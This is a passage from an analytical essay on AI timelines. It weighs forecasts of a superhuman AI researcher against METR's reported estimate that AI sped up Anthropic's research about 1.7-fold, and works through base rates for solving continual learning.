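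Before the November update, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030, and Kokotajlo gave even odds that one would exist before 2029. The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so their probabilities are higher than the actual chance that these systems will exist by the forecast dates.

If learning an unfamiliar job counts as a cognitive task, the last row also implies a forecast for continual learning. An AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would probably have to learn a new job about as well as they do, or do the job so well without learning that it didn't need to.

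### How much AI speeds up AI research

The November change came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing staff and examining internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

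The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. Lifland and his co-authors read this as a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which is about what you get by adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original rate of 1.

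This counts against part of Patel's objection, because today's models already seem to make AI research faster even though they learn very little on the job. But METR found that people remain in control and use AI mostly as an assistant. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Patel doubted that AI could discover a new learning algorithm, and nobody has shown that it can.

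Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. Both figures could be roughly right if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, since the whole job would then take about half as long. Speeding up the first part further would help little, because even an infinite speedup there would make the whole job only 2.2 times as fast.

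The evidence for a lasting acceleration is weaker than the headline figure suggests. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the little-known site Bot Mutiny, reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow.

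The case for acceleration also depends on models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

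Data from real work point to slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in practice are much shorter than benchmark trends imply. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicted. Naam had hardly any data from Anthropic, so he doesn't directly contradict METR. The pace of progress could have doubled on well-defined tasks while increasing much less on messy ones.

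Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI assistance. In 2024, when models could do very little to help researchers, growth in Epoch AI's index rose from about eight points a year to about 15.

Kokotajlo's argument also depends on AI being good at choosing and designing experiments, which researchers call research taste. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports on a new benchmark that compared models with 24 human experts on eight tasks from real AI development. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt, and the models' scores had been doubling roughly every three months. The benchmark tests how well a model runs and interprets experiments, but the testers choose the problem. Someone trying to solve continual learning would also have to decide which of many unpromising ideas to pursue.

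### Updating on a surprising measurement

Lifland and colleagues ran their model many times with different parameters and used METR's result to filter the runs. They kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the median date moved later.

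Filtering this way treats a very uncertain estimate as exact. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Suppose METR's result was four times as likely if the true speedup was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. Someone who trusted the model should then have raised that 4% only to about 14%. The alternative is to conclude that the model was wrong. The group accepts this and has started looking for the reason, but if the model was wrong, the predictions of its filtered runs also deserve less weight.

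They also extrapolated several trends without the full model, including research taste, self-reported uplift and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. These gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is encouraging, but several of the trends come from the same company, so they are not fully independent.

Other forecasters who know this evidence have changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, compares Kokotajlo's view with that of Ege Erdil, who argues for reasoning from the difficulty of a task. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation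 is 2040.

### What faster research does to an old stall

The base rate for catastrophic forgetting comes from 37 years of failure. People did that work with almost no help from AI, so if AI speeds up research, each future year will contain more attempts than a past year did. A forecaster can account for this in Davidson's formula by increasing the number of future trials. The table uses his method with a first-trial probability of 1 in 50. The last column again applies the judgement that recent work on updating weights multiplies the odds by four.

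| Speed of research compared with the past | Chance of a solution within ten years | After allowing for recent work |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 31% |
| 1.7 times | 17% | 45% |
| 5 times | 37% | 70% |

The speedup that METR's figures suggest is therefore a good reason to give the long stall less weight, but not to rule it out. Kokotajlo's argument depends on a speedup closer to the one in the last row. At 1.7 times the old pace, five to 15 years of remaining work would take about three to nine years, rather than the one to three he suggested. He would reply that the speedup is still growing, and METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop it over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

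The table also assumes that AI speeds up work on continual learning as much as other work, which the little available evidence doesn't support. Both versions of Claude Opus in Apple's comparison came out after Anthropic's progress had accelerated, and the later one gained slightly less from its memory on average. An index of well-defined tasks could rise quickly without any improvement in how models learn from experience.

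### Several unsolved problems at once

Some people think AGI can't arrive until several scientific problems are solved. One such list has six: continual learning, planning at several levels of detail, learning from video, learning from few examples, generalising to new situations, and reliability. On this view, language models have made no real progress on any of them, and nobody can predict when basic science will succeed. The argument draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who compared extending a trend without explaining its cause to believing in magic. The conclusion is that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and that beyond this nobody can say whether it is 30 years away or 120.

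The two halves of that conclusion are hard to reconcile. If the dates were completely unknowable, nobody could say that AGI was very unlikely within ten years. That claim is a forecast based on a judgment of how hard the problems are.

The length of the list matters for a timeline because the chances multiply, as they did for the parts of a route. If each problem has an 80% chance of being solved by some date, and the problems are independent, the chance that all six are solved by then is only 26%. That figure is probably too low, because the problems overlap. A system that learned efficiently from a few examples would probably also learn continually and generalise more easily. Researchers can study such connections even when they can't predict when the problems will be solved.

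The claim of no progress now looks weak for some of the six. A model that finishes tasks that take people a working week must be able to plan to some extent, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to explain without some ability to generalise. The claim is more plausible for continual learning through lasting changes to the weights.

The argument also applies to obstacles that nobody has listed. Patel observed in December 2025 that general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning had each once looked like enough for AGI. Models got much better at all three, and AGI still didn't arrive. He expected significant progress on continual learning by 2030, but he also expected that AGI would need something else. In the formula, a 30% chance of such an obstacle would lower r from 0.7 to 0.49, so the chance of AGI would be at most 49% even if continual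 learning arrived.
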